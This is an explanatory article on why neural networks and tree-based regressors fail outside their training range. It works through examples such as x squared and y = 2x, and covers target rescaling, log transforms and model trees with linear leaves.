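# Why learned regressors fail outside their training range, and how transforming growing quantities helps

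## What it means for a regressor to extrapolate

Regression is the task of predicting a number from other numbers, such as the price of a flat from its floor area, or tomorrow's electricity demand from the date and the weather. A regressor is a model fitted to examples with known answers. Each example pairs inputs, x, with a target, y, and fitting means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions are close to the targets. The usual measure of closeness is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between predictions and targets. Squaring makes one large miss count more than several small ones with the same total. For a linear formula such as y = a + bx, choosing a and b to minimize this sum is called least squares.

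A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so practitioners hold some examples back and test on those. The held-out examples normally come from the same pool, with the same spread of floor areas and the same seasons. A low held-out error is therefore good evidence that the model will predict well for new cases of the same kind, but only weak evidence that it will do so for a flat twice as large as any in the pool.

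A decision tree, a widely used kind of model, makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the floor area exceeds 80 square metres. Each answer leads to another question or to an end point, called a leaf. The prediction at a leaf is the average target of the training examples that landed there. Fitting the tree means searching for questions that make the targets within each leaf as similar as possible. With one input, the resulting function looks like a staircase, flat within each leaf and jumping between leaves.

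A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, such as max(0, z) in a ReLU network or the S-shaped tanh. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the squared error. With enough units, a network can approximate practically any continuous curve over a bounded region, but this guarantee does not extend outside that region.

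### Outside the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation error as the expected value of ℓ(f(x), g(x)) when x is drawn from a distribution P over inputs outside the support of the training data. Here f is the fitted model, g is the true function, and ℓ is a loss such as the squared error. The support is the set of inputs that the source of the training data can produce. A model may be nearly right just outside the support and badly wrong further out, so an extrapolation error means little without a description of P.

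The support is also hard to work with because nobody observes it. A normal distribution can produce any number, so if inputs are normally distributed, none would count as extrapolation under the strict definition. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) starts from the same definition but adds that, in practice, the range of a finite sample matters too, since flexible methods struggle wherever examples are scarce, even inside the support.

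For one variable, the training range runs from the smallest observed value to the largest. With several variables, a point can lie within the range of each and still be unlike the training data. Suppose the flats in a data set run from 30 to 150 square metres and from one room to six. A flat of 30 square metres with six rooms lies within both ranges but resembles nothing in the data. The convex hull is a stricter boundary. It is the smallest region without dents that contains every training point, which in two dimensions is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as the case where a new point lies inside the hull and extrapolation as the case where it lies outside.

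By that standard, models with many inputs hardly ever interpolate. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely lies inside the hull of N earlier ones if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside it if N is smaller. At d = 100 the threshold is about eleven trillion examples. The reason, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also gives, is that volume in many dimensions concentrates near the boundary. Shrinking the radius of a 100-dimensional ball by 5% leaves only 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of its volume. Nearly every point therefore lies in the thin outer shell, where there is almost always some direction in which it extends further than all the others.

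Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues fed ImageNet photographs, including a million for training, through a pretrained image network and kept a random selection of the 512 numbers the network uses to represent each picture. With 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test photographs fell inside the training hull, compared with 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership does not indicate accuracy, since networks classify such pictures well. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) still cites the geometric argument as a reason to develop methods that directly target points outside the support.

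Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the conclusion that networks extrapolate all the time. He trained classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, then used a second network to compress the activity of their 128-unit last hidden layer. Compressing it to eight numbers, sometimes four, preserved the original accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the hull of the training data. But he too found that hull membership predicted accuracy poorly, and that closeness to the training examples predicted it better.

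The two sides disagree about what "extrapolation" means but agree that the hull is the wrong thing to check. Environmental scientists meet the same problem when their sampling sites cluster in a few well-studied areas. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) argues that large gaps between the clusters can be as hard to predict as new territory, even though they lie inside the hull. Sarle's FAQ on neural networks gives a looser definition that covers these gaps, in which interpolation applies to cases "more or less surrounded by nearby training cases" and everything else is extrapolation.

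Experimenters can avoid most of this by moving the test points outward in every variable at once. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026), for example, describes training inputs between 0 and 1 in each variable and three sets of test inputs, with ranges of 0 to 1, 0.8 to 1.5, and 1.3 to 2. The middle set is supposed to overlap partly with the training range. If its points were evenly spread, 2/7 of them would fall inside the training range with one input variable, but only about 0.2% would with five.

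Extrapolation problems caused by growth often involve only one or two variables, such as time, size or distance. With a single input, the range and the convex hull of the training data are the same interval, so if the data cover 1 to 2, x = 10 is outside by any definition.

### Growth order and stationarity

How badly a prediction fails out there depends largely on how fast the target rises. The growth order of a function describes its rise for large inputs and ignores constant factors, so that 3x and 100x are both linear. One function has a higher growth order than another if their ratio increases without limit. A few values are enough to see the differences:

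| x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logarithmic, log₂ x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| linear, 3x | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| quadratic, x² | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| exponential, 2ˣ | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |

Each time x doubles, the logarithm increases by 1, the linear function doubles, the quadratic quadruples and the exponential is squared. The quadratic and the exponential are equal at x = 2 and x = 4, but differ by a factor of 256 at x = 16.

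A time series without any such drift is stationary. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties do not depend on the time of observation. A series with a trend or a seasonal pattern is therefore not stationary. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* lists the statistical properties as the mean, the variance and the autocorrelation, which is the correlation of a series with its own past.

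Adding 0 to the first value of the sequence 4, 6, 5, 3, 5, 4, 6, 1 to the second, 2 to the third, and so on gives the rising sequence 4, 7, 7, 6, 9, 9, 12. In the original sequence, the first four values range from 3 to 6, and the next three stay within that range. In the rising sequence, the first four values range from 4 to 7, and the next three are all above it.

Every forecast is an extrapolation in time, since the future is never in the training data. For a stationary series this does little harm, because the forecaster can assume that the mean and spread will not change. The earliest definitions that Balestriero and colleagues found, by Kolmogorov in 1941 and Wiener in 1949, used "extrapolation" only for predicting the future of a stationary process. A quantity can also be stationary in an input other than time. The price of a flat rises with its floor area, but the price per square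 metre may have much the same distribution among large flats as among small ones. If so, it is stationary in floor area.

### Predicting on another scale

That suggests a general remedy: let the model work with quantities that behave better than the original ones, and convert its answer back. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, write the result as

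prediction(x) = ψ⁻¹(h(φ(x))).

Here φ is the input transform, h the fitted model and ψ the target transform, which must be invertible. Training fits h to predict ψ(y) from φ(x). To make a prediction for a new input, we apply φ, then h, then ψ⁻¹, which undoes the target transform and is called the back-transform. If only the input or only the target is transformed, the other transform is the identity.

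Suppose both transforms are the base-10 logarithm and the true rule is y = x². Then log y = 2 log x, so the model only has to fit a straight line on the new scale. For x = 10, the input becomes 1, the line gives 2, and the back-transform returns 10², or 100. A different pair of transforms would give a different straight line on the new scale and a different curve on the original one. The modeller has to choose the transforms, because the formula doesn't specify them.

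### A running example: x squared, from 1 to 2

Aguilar and colleagues use the same rule for one of their controlled experiments. The target is y = x². Training inputs lie between 1 and 2, test inputs outside the range lie between 2 and 10, and the experimenters add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the targets. They train on 150 points and test on 300 inside the range and 300 outside it. (They pair the curve with an exponential that nearly coincides with it between 1 and 2.)

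Xu and colleagues, who proved that wide ReLU networks tend towards straight lines far from the origin, credit two 1992 papers with showing that networks fail to extrapolate even simple polynomials. These are Haley and Soloway's *Extrapolation limitations of multilayer feedforward neural networks* and Barnard and Wessels's *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*. The abstract of the second paper instead focuses on odd behaviour of networks in a diagnosis application. It attributes this behaviour to a mismatch between technique and task rather than a defect in the network, since some applications require extrapolation and others only interpolation.

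To compare predictions, Aguilar and colleagues divide the mean absolute error by the mean absolute true value and express the result in per cent. The in-range error is this measure on unseen points inside the training range, and the out-of-range error is the same measure on points outside it. For a positive target, predicting zero everywhere scores exactly 100%. Large true values weigh heavily in this measure. In the running example, the stretch from 6 to 10 accounts for 79% of the denominator.

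Two crude rules show the rough size of the error. The first repeats the last value in the training range, 2² = 4. If the test points are spread evenly from 2 to 10, the average of x² over them is (10³ − 2³)/(3 × 8), or 41.3. A constant 4 is too low by 37.3 on average, which is about 90% of that average. The second rule follows the tangent at x = 2, where the slope is 4, and so predicts 4x − 4. This is too low by x² − 4x + 4 = (x − 2)², which averages 21.3, or about 52% of the average of x². At x = 10, where x² is 100, the first rule predicts 4 and the second predicts 36.

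Both figures depend on where the test stops. If it ended at 3 instead of 10, repeating the last value would give an error of about 37%, and the tangent would give an error of only about 5%.

A least-squares line does slightly worse than the tangent because it follows the average slope between 1 and 2 instead of the slope at 2. Without noise, the line would be 3x − 13/6, with an out-of-range error of 61.7%. Aguilar and colleagues measured 61.8% for a straight-line fit. They also trained a neural network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on the untransformed numbers. Inside the training range, the network's error was 1.2%, compared with 2.8% for the line. Outside the range, the network's error was 85.1%, about five points lower than the error from always predicting 4.

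## Why data from one range do not settle what lies outside it

Many functions fit any given data about equally well but differ outside the data's range, and a low in-range error doesn't show which one the model has learned. A closer fit between 1 and 2 would therefore not have fixed the tanh network's large error beyond 2.

### What universal approximation covers

Neural networks' reputation for being able to learn any function comes from the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous target function, any compact region (closed and bounded, such as the interval from 1 to 2) and any tolerance, some network with one hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the target everywhere in the region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this for any continuous activation function (the fixed nonlinear function inside each unit) that is not a polynomial. No single number of units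 works for all targets. The theorem establishes only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it.

Polynomials have the same property on compact regions, by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Far outside the region, however, a polynomial of degree 9 grows like x⁹, while a ReLU network with one input eventually follows a straight line. Polynomials and ReLU networks can both match the same target as closely as we like inside the region, so a close match there cannot determine how the model behaves outside it.

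Applying the theorem to a larger region, such as 1 to 10, doesn't help. It applies to every continuous function on that region, including one that follows x² up to 2 and then falls to zero. Some network therefore fits the training range of 1 to 2 almost perfectly but predicts roughly zero at x = 10, and data from the training range contain no evidence against it.

The theorem fails for many ordinary functions over the whole real line. Van Nuland (2023) notes in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* that the usual versions allow errors to grow exponentially or faster with the size of the input. He gives sin x and eˣ as functions that no network can approximate to a fixed tolerance everywhere, unless its activation function is tailored to them. For example, a tanh network with one input approaches a constant at each end of the line because each of its units does. But sin x keeps oscillating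 between −1 and 1, so the error keeps returning to about 1 or more, whatever the constant is.

### Two curves that nearly coincide

The exponential that Aguilar and colleagues pair with x² is 4^(x−1), which equals x² at both ends of the training range.

| x | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 100 |
| 4^(x−1) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 262,144 |

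Between x = 1 and x = 2, the curves differ by at most about 0.26, near x = 1.61. At x = 10, the exponential is more than 2,600 times as large as the other curve.

Aguilar and colleagues call two functions observationally equivalent on a range, to within ε, if their root-mean-square gap over the training inputs is at most ε. This gap is the square root of the average squared difference between the functions. For inputs spread evenly from 1 to 2, it is about 0.187, or 7.5% of the root-mean-square value of x².

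Functions can agree exactly on the observed range and still differ greatly outside it. For example, x² + c·max(0, x − 2) equals x² up to x = 2 for every value of c, but beyond that point a large enough c can make the difference as large as we like. No number of observations between 1 and 2 could distinguish these functions.

A modeller might object that natural processes rarely have a kink exactly where the data stop. Requiring the candidate functions to be real analytic excludes such kinks. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point of its domain, and two analytic functions on the same connected domain that agree on an interval agree everywhere on that domain. *ANGLE* (2026), which presents a method for predicting angles, uses this fact to show that agreement on the training data can force agreement beyond them.

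But the agreement has to be exact, and a finite set of noisy measurements can only show that two functions are close. For example, sin x and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial are both analytic, but Aguilar and colleagues calculate that the root-mean-square gap between them is 0.0016 from −π to π and about 230 from π to 3π.

### How often a test can pick the right curve

With noisy data, even two known candidates can be hard to tell apart. Suppose we know that the truth is one of two functions with a root-mean-square gap of at most ε, and we have n observations with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. A test is any rule that takes these data and names one of the two. Aguilar and colleagues prove that

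worst-case probability of a correct answer ≤ Φ(√n · ε / (2σ)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. It is 50% at z = 0, 84% at z = 1 and 98% at z = 2. "Worst-case" refers to whichever of the two truths the test identifies less reliably. Otherwise, a test that always named x² would look perfect whenever x² was true.

The proof treats the n observed values as a single point in n-dimensional space. Each of the two candidate functions predicts a point in that space, and the two predictions lie roughly √n · ε apart. Noise moves the observed point away from the true prediction, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best test chooses the prediction nearer the observed point, and it errs when the noise along the line between the two predictions exceeds half their distance, √n · ε / 2. Dividing this half-distance by σ gives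 the argument of Φ. Averaging over random input positions cannot raise the result above the bound.

For x² and the exponential, with ε = 0.187, the bound gives these ceilings:

| Observations | Noise σ | Highest possible worst-case success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 59% |
| 150 | 2 | 72% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 99% |
| 150 | 0.2 | over 99.9999% |

With σ = 2 and 25 observations, no analysis can do much better than a coin toss. Raising the ceiling to 95% would take about 1,230 observations, compared with 13 at σ = 0.2, because ten times the noise requires a hundred times the data. The ceiling also applies to held-out errors and any other score computed only from data in the range.

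The last row describes Aguilar and colleagues' experiment. They concede that the bound is almost uninformative there and in their other low-noise comparisons of this kind. A test given both curves in advance would almost never confuse them.

The difficulty remains because modellers usually compare families of curves, with coefficients fitted to the data, rather than two fixed curves. Suppose the truth is 4^(x−1) and the alternative can be any quadratic, not just x². The closest quadratic between 1 and 2 is about 1.99x² − 3.06x + 2.11, which has a root-mean-square gap of 0.017 from the exponential. With 150 observations and σ = 0.2, the highest possible accuracy in telling the two apart drops to about 70%. At x = 10, the quadratic gives about 170, while the exponential gives 262,144.

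Aguilar and colleagues saw a similar failure with sine-wave data and noise of only 0.01. Cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out parts of the training data, picked the correct form in 81.3% of runs and a polynomial of degree 7 or 9 in the rest.

### How this differs from "no free lunch"

The need for outside assumptions is an old theme in machine learning, usually associated with the no-free-lunch theorems that Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a forecaster who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories. Any fixed forecasting rule makes no mistakes in one of them, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.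 If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule therefore has an average error of 50%.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the equal weighting, which they argue amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under this weighting, the third morning is still as likely to be bad as good after two tasty ones. It would also make a point between two training examples as unpredictable as one far away, so it cannot explain why so many regressors succeed inside the training range and fail outside it.

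Assuming that the target is smooth makes it possible again to predict between closely spaced examples. It does not help to separate x² from 4^(x−1), since both are smooth, yet the two curves are already 7 apart at x = 3. Aguilar and colleagues stress this contrast, noting that their bound requires only two well-behaved candidates and that the remedy is data from beyond the range.

The two lines of work agree that learning needs something besides data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate functions. We can justify such a method relative to its model. Least squares, for instance, finds the best-fitting line, but it doesn't show that the true relationship is a line. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes the related point that generalization depends on how well an algorithm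 is "aligned" with the real world.

### Must a model compute the true rule?

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a model generalizes outside its training data only if what it computes is "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. The model's parts and operations must correspond to those of the process, so that the two agree by construction on every admissible input. If the process is x², a program that squares its input meets this condition, apart from rounding, but a ReLU network fitted to x² does not, however small its error, because its graph is made of straight pieces.

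Rocha and colleagues' main evidence is that networks fail selectively. They argue that failure would be much more uniform if insufficient data or poor optimization were the underlying cause. For example, a ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and after training on an interval that contains the kink at zero, it extrapolates with almost no error. The data must also distinguish the right function from the others the network can represent. A network might be able to represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three of them does not determine the other forty-seven.

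If the chosen form is correct everywhere and noiseless data determine its coefficients, the error is zero at any distance from the training range, as Aguilar and colleagues show. Rocha and colleagues assert the converse, that exactness is necessary, but acknowledge that they have not proved it.

The converse is just a restatement if "generalizes" means being exactly right on every input, because a model that generalizes then computes the same function as the true rule by definition. The proposed refutation has the same problem. Rocha and colleagues would accept as a counterexample a fitted approximation that exactly matches a rule that is not piecewise linear, even on inputs chosen to expose the approximation. But a model that passed every such test would no longer be an approximation in any useful sense.

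Requiring the model to use the same operations as the process behind the data makes the claim less circular but also less plausible. Adding the first x odd numbers gives x² without any multiplication. A model that worked this way would be right for every positive whole number x, even if the process multiplied x by itself.

The useful part of the criterion is that a modeller can check, before any test, whether a model can express the rule at all. If it cannot, more data from the same range will not make it exact at every distance. This prediction follows from the limits of each kind of model, such as the straight-line result of Xu and colleagues, and doesn't need a general theory of structural equivalence.

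Extrapolation can also be useful without being exact. Aguilar and colleagues fitted a power law for the orbital periods of 1,881 planets closer to their stars than half the Earth–Sun distance. They tested it on 481 planets further out, up to 20 Earth–Sun distances. The fitted exponent for distance was 1.493, compared with 1.5 in Kepler's third law, and the error on the more distant planets was 3.8%. Over a fortyfold increase in distance, the slightly low exponent causes an error of only about 2.6%. Kepler's law is also an approximation, since it ignores the planet's mass.

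A model with the wrong form can still be fairly accurate near its data. The tangent to x² at x = 2 has an error of only about 5% between 2 and 3, and Rocha and colleagues could not explain this, as they could for the power law, by replying that the form is right and only the coefficients are off. In a similar case that they report, a network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, trained on x² between −3 and 3, follows the parabola tolerably well out to 6 before diverging. They explicitly separate accuracy from exactness, so such cases do not contradict their criterion. But the cases limit its practical reach, because someone who needs a forecast slightly beyond the data may be content with an error of 5%.

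Guarantees for approximate extrapolation still need an assumption about the region outside the data, but it can be much weaker than knowing the rule. If a function's second derivative stays between −M and M, the tangent at the edge of the data is off by at most Md²/2 at distance d. For x², M is 2, so if the data end at x = 2, the error bound is 0.01 at x = 2.1 and 64 at x = 10. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* describes a method by Buriticá and Engelke that controls the relative error beyond the data, up to a distance that depends on the sample size. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) derives an error bound from the family of candidate functions and the positions of the training and test inputs. This bound grows as a power of the distance between the training and test inputs.

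## What decision trees, forests and boosted trees predict outside the range

Simple arithmetic on four noiseless examples of y = 2x shows whether a tree-based model can express a rule whose output grows with its input. The inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the targets are 2, 4, 6 and 8.

### A single tree

The fitting algorithm starts with all four examples in one group and tries a threshold between each pair of neighbouring inputs, usually the midpoints 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. For each threshold, it computes the mean target on either side and sums the squared differences between the targets and their side's mean. The total is 8 for a split at 1.5 or 3.5 and 4 for a split at 2.5, so the tree first splits at 2.5. A tree that stops there predicts 3 for inputs up to 2.5 and 7 for larger ones. Splitting the two groups again, at 1.5 and 3.5, leaves one example in each leaf.

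At x = 10, where the true value is 20, the two-leaf tree predicts 7 and the fully grown tree predicts 8. Every threshold lies between two training inputs, so an input beyond the last threshold falls on the same side of every threshold as the largest training input and ends in the same leaf. With several inputs, increasing one has no further effect once it passes its last threshold, although changing the others can still lead to a different leaf.

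A fully grown tree trained on noise-free values of x² for x between 1 and 2 predicts the last training value, 4, for every larger x. Repeating the last value gave an error of about 90% for x between 2 and 10.

The flat stretch can begin well inside the training range. Ulmer-Moll, Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation*, trained a random forest, which averages many trees, to predict the radii of planets from seven properties of the planet and its star. They then varied one of these properties for a given planet and held the others fixed. For one planet, the predicted radius stayed constant above a stellar mass of 1.6 solar masses, although the training data reached 2.8. For another, it stayed constant below a stellar temperature of 4,500 K, although the training data went down to 2,560 K.

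### The ceiling of a random forest

Each tree in a random forest trains on a bootstrap resample, which consists of n random draws, with replacement, from the n training examples. Some examples appear several times in a resample and others not at all. The forest's prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets:

f(x) = w₁(x)·y₁ + w₂(x)·y₂ + … + wₙ(x)·yₙ.

A forest's prediction f(x) is a weighted average of the training targets. Each tree gives equal weight to the training examples in the leaf that x reaches, counting repeats, and no weight to the others. The forest averages these weights over its trees. Because the weights are never negative and add up to 1, f(x) can't be above the largest training target or below the smallest. Growing more or deeper trees doesn't remove this limit. Ghosal and Hooker (2021), in *Generalised Boosted Forests*, use this property to explain why their forests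 can't reach some true values.

A forest often stays below its ceiling because some resamples omit the largest example. With four examples, this happens in (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, of resamples. Fully grown trees predict about 7.23 at x = 10 when averaged over all possible resamples, while a single tree fitted to all the data predicts 8.

Averaging also compresses predictions inside the range. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) gives an example from a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Observed fuel consumption, excluding outliers, ran from about 240 to 1,150 litres per hour, but the random forest's predictions covered only 445 to 845. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients, reproduced the observed spread closely. The ceiling may not be the cause here, since a forest can compress its predictions even when the training data cover every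 value in the test set.

### Why boosting can overshoot but stays flat

Gradient boosting adds trees together instead of averaging them. *Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance* (2026) gives the standard form,

ŷ(x) = ŷ₀ + η·T₁(x) + η·T₂(x) + … + η·T_M(x),

where ŷ₀ is the mean training target and each tree T fits the residuals, meaning the errors that the earlier terms leave. The learning rate η scales down each tree's contribution, but setting it to 1 keeps the arithmetic short.

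For the four examples, the starting value is 5 and the residuals are −3, −1, 1 and 3. A two-leaf tree splits them at 2.5 and adds −2 on the left and +2 on the right. This leaves residuals of −1, 1, −1 and 1. Splits at 1.5 and 3.5 now reduce the error equally. If we choose 3.5, the second tree adds −1/3 on the left and +1 on the right. The third tree splits at 1.5, adding −2/3 on the left and +2/9 on the right.

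| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true value, 2x | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| one tree, two leaves | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| one tree, fully grown | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| three boosted trees | 2 | 2.89 | 6.89 | 8.22 | 8.22 | 8.22 |

The boosted prediction exceeds the largest target because the third tree uses one leaf value for the inputs 2, 3 and 4. That value corrects a prediction that was too low at x = 2, but it also raises the prediction at x = 4, which was already right. *Gradient tree boosting with random output projections for multi-label classification* (2019) points out that predictions of boosted trees are also weighted combinations of the training targets. Here the weights beyond 3.5 are −1/6, 1/6, 1/18 and 17/18. They add up to 1, but one is negative, so the argument that a forest cannot predict above the largest training target does not apply.

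Once an input exceeds the largest threshold in any of the trees, each tree's prediction is constant, so their sum is too. Adding more trees can change that constant, but the prediction beyond the largest threshold still won't rise or fall as the input grows.

### How large the failures are in practice

*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) calls the failure to extrapolate the main weakness of tree ensembles. This failure matters when operators extend a solar plant, when the panels degrade, or when the weather is unlike any in the training data.

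*Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) reports an extreme case from an online marketplace for field-service jobs. Islam and Mohammed trained boosted trees on the monthly spending of 5,658 individual buyers, with each buyer's earlier spending among the inputs, then used the model to forecast the total for all buyers. The total was about 8 times as large as the largest single series, and the forecasts were 30 to 50 times too low.

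If a model cannot predict more than c and the true value is g times c, its relative error is at least 1 − 1/g, or 87.5% for g = 8. The measured error, which Islam and Mohammed calculate by averaging the percentage errors of individual months, was 97.8%. It was above the minimum because the outermost leaves averaged many examples instead of returning the largest value. On sales data from the M5 forecasting competition, the total was 113 times the largest series and the forecast was 496 times too low.

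A much smaller gap already causes large errors. In simulated data, Islam and Mohammed raised the total step by step from about the size of the largest series to ten times that size. At 1.15 times, the minimum error is 13% and the measured error was 34%. At twice the size, the figures were 50% and 59%. An overshoot like the one in the hand calculation is possible, but it did not reduce the error here, because no forecast in the 48 fits exceeded 95% of the largest training target. Deeper trees, up to 3,000 boosting rounds, longer histories and labels for the individual series did not prevent the collapse either.

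Training data from outside the original range helped, but only with enough weight. Adding the M5 total to the training data as one more series reduced the error to 87.5%. Giving its few rows as much combined weight as all the individual series reduced it to 14.1%. But when Islam and Mohammed forecast a year ahead by feeding each prediction back in as an input, the growing total again rose above the highest leaf value, and the error averaged 34% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

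A flat prediction can also be too high. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports that XGBoost, a boosting library, greatly overestimated two alarm thresholds on the network's most stressed day, when one input reached 15.3, compared with a training maximum of 7.5. Its squared errors were about 13 and 114 times those of always predicting the test average. The paper attributes this to extrapolation failure. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because flat predictions would be this high only if the outermost leaves held values far above the true ones.

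### Which transforms can help

Taking the logarithm of an input does not help an ordinary tree, because the split "x > 2.5" separates the training examples in the same way as "log x > log 2.5". The same is true of any other increasing function, and a decreasing one only swaps the two sides. The possible partitions of the training data are therefore exactly the same, as are their leaf averages and squared errors.

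Taking the logarithm of the input can slightly move a tree's threshold between two training points. The midpoint between 2 and 3 on the log scale corresponds to √6, or about 2.45, instead of 2.5, so predictions can change for new inputs between 2.45 and 2.5. At x = 10, the fully grown tree still predicts 8. Taking logarithms of both the input and the target turns x² into a straight line, which a linear model can fit easily, but the tree's predictions remain constant outside the training range.

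A tree trained on the log of the target still cannot predict above the largest training target. Each leaf averages logs, so converting back gives the geometric mean of the leaf's targets, which cannot exceed the largest of them. In the four-example case, the best first split moves to 1.5, so the upper leaf of a two-leaf tree holds the targets 4, 6 and 8 and predicts about 5.77, lower than the 7 predicted without logs. In Islam and Mohammed's simulated data, taking logs of the target and its past values changed the error from 94.7% to 94.5%.

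With boosting, the back-transform can also magnify an overshoot. Ghosal and Hooker fitted two forests in sequence to simulated counts on a log scale. In a run they present to illustrate the problem, the first forest reduced the mean squared error on the log scale from 2.09 to 1.21 but raised it on the original scale from 90 to 455. They attribute the increase to a few very high counts that pulled up the predictions for nearby test points; exponentiation then enlarged the errors. The second forest reduced the error on the original scale to 174, still nearly twice the 90 from a constant prediction.

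The transformed target must be about as large outside the training range as inside it. In the four-example case, dividing the target by x gives 2 for every example. A tree fitted to these ratios predicts 2 everywhere. The true ratio is also 2 outside the training range, so multiplying the prediction by x = 10 gives the correct value, 20.

For many series of different sizes, the equivalent step is to divide each by its own average level and multiply the forecast by that level. With this scaling, Islam and Mohammed reduced the one-month-ahead error to 5.4% for the marketplace and 8.2% for M5. The scaled forecasts still have a ceiling, and a total that keeps growing relative to its past average will eventually reach it. When they forecast M5 a year ahead by feeding each month's forecast back in as input, the error reached 28% in the twelfth month. Predicting changes instead of levels, or subtracting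 a fitted trend first, as regression-enhanced random forests do, addresses this growth directly.

### Fitting lines in the leaves

A modeller can replace each leaf's average with a linear regression instead of changing the target, which gives a model tree. In the four-example case, the upper leaf contains the points (3, 6) and (4, 8). The line through them is y = 2x, so the prediction at x = 10 is 20. A monotone input transform now affects the predictions, because it changes the line within each leaf.

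On a curve, a linear leaf extrapolates at roughly the last slope in the data. If the outermost leaf for x² covers 1.75 to 2, a least-squares line fitted there to noiseless data predicts about 34 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The error between 2 and 10 is about 54%, compared with 90% for the flat tree and 52% for the tangent at x = 2.

Smaller leaves follow the final slope more closely but estimate it less reliably. With 150 evenly spaced points and noise of 0.2, the leaf from 1.75 to 2 contains about 37 points, and noise shifts its prediction at x = 10 by a standard deviation of about 3.7. If the leaf contains only the last five points, the standard deviation is about 76. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* warns that linear leaves can extrapolate aggressively and with unjustified confidence, especially when they contain few or biased observations.

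The boosting library LightGBM offers optional linear leaves, and Islam and Mohammed tested them on the forecasting problem described above. When training minimized absolute errors, the forecast error stayed at 99.9%. When training minimized squared errors, with the best of five penalty settings, the forecast error averaged 38% but ranged from 12% to 70% depending on the random seed. Rescaling the series worked better and far more consistently.

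*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* puts a Gaussian process in each leaf, a probability distribution over curves that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. Near the centre of a leaf's training inputs, the model predicts the ordinary leaf average. Further away, it shifts smoothly to the Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance. But far from its data, a Gaussian process usually returns to a mean function whose form the modeller chose in advance, though its coefficients may be fitted. The order of long-range growth, such as linear or quadratic, is therefore still an assumption.

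### Drawing the thresholds at random

*Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (Numata and Tanaka, 2020) combines linear leaves with random thresholds. The method draws the threshold between neighbouring inputs a and b from a normal distribution centred on their midpoint, with standard deviation (b − a)/(2k), where k = 5 in most of the experiments. The prediction is usually the median over many trees, which limits the influence of leaves with badly fitted lines.

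Random thresholds vary from tree to tree, so combining the trees smooths out the large steps that a forest produces where data are sparse. Beyond the last example, the slope comes from the linear regressions in the leaves, because trees with constant leaves would remain flat there wherever the thresholds fell.

Numata and Tanaka tested the method on the water solubility of 1,290 chemical compounds, using ten random splits into training and test data. An anomaly detector identified test compounds whose chemical descriptors were unlike those in the training data. For these compounds, the method's mean absolute error in log solubility was 0.631, compared with 0.657 for a random forest and 0.630 for Extra Trees, an established method with random thresholds but constant leaves. These differences are smaller than the variation between splits.

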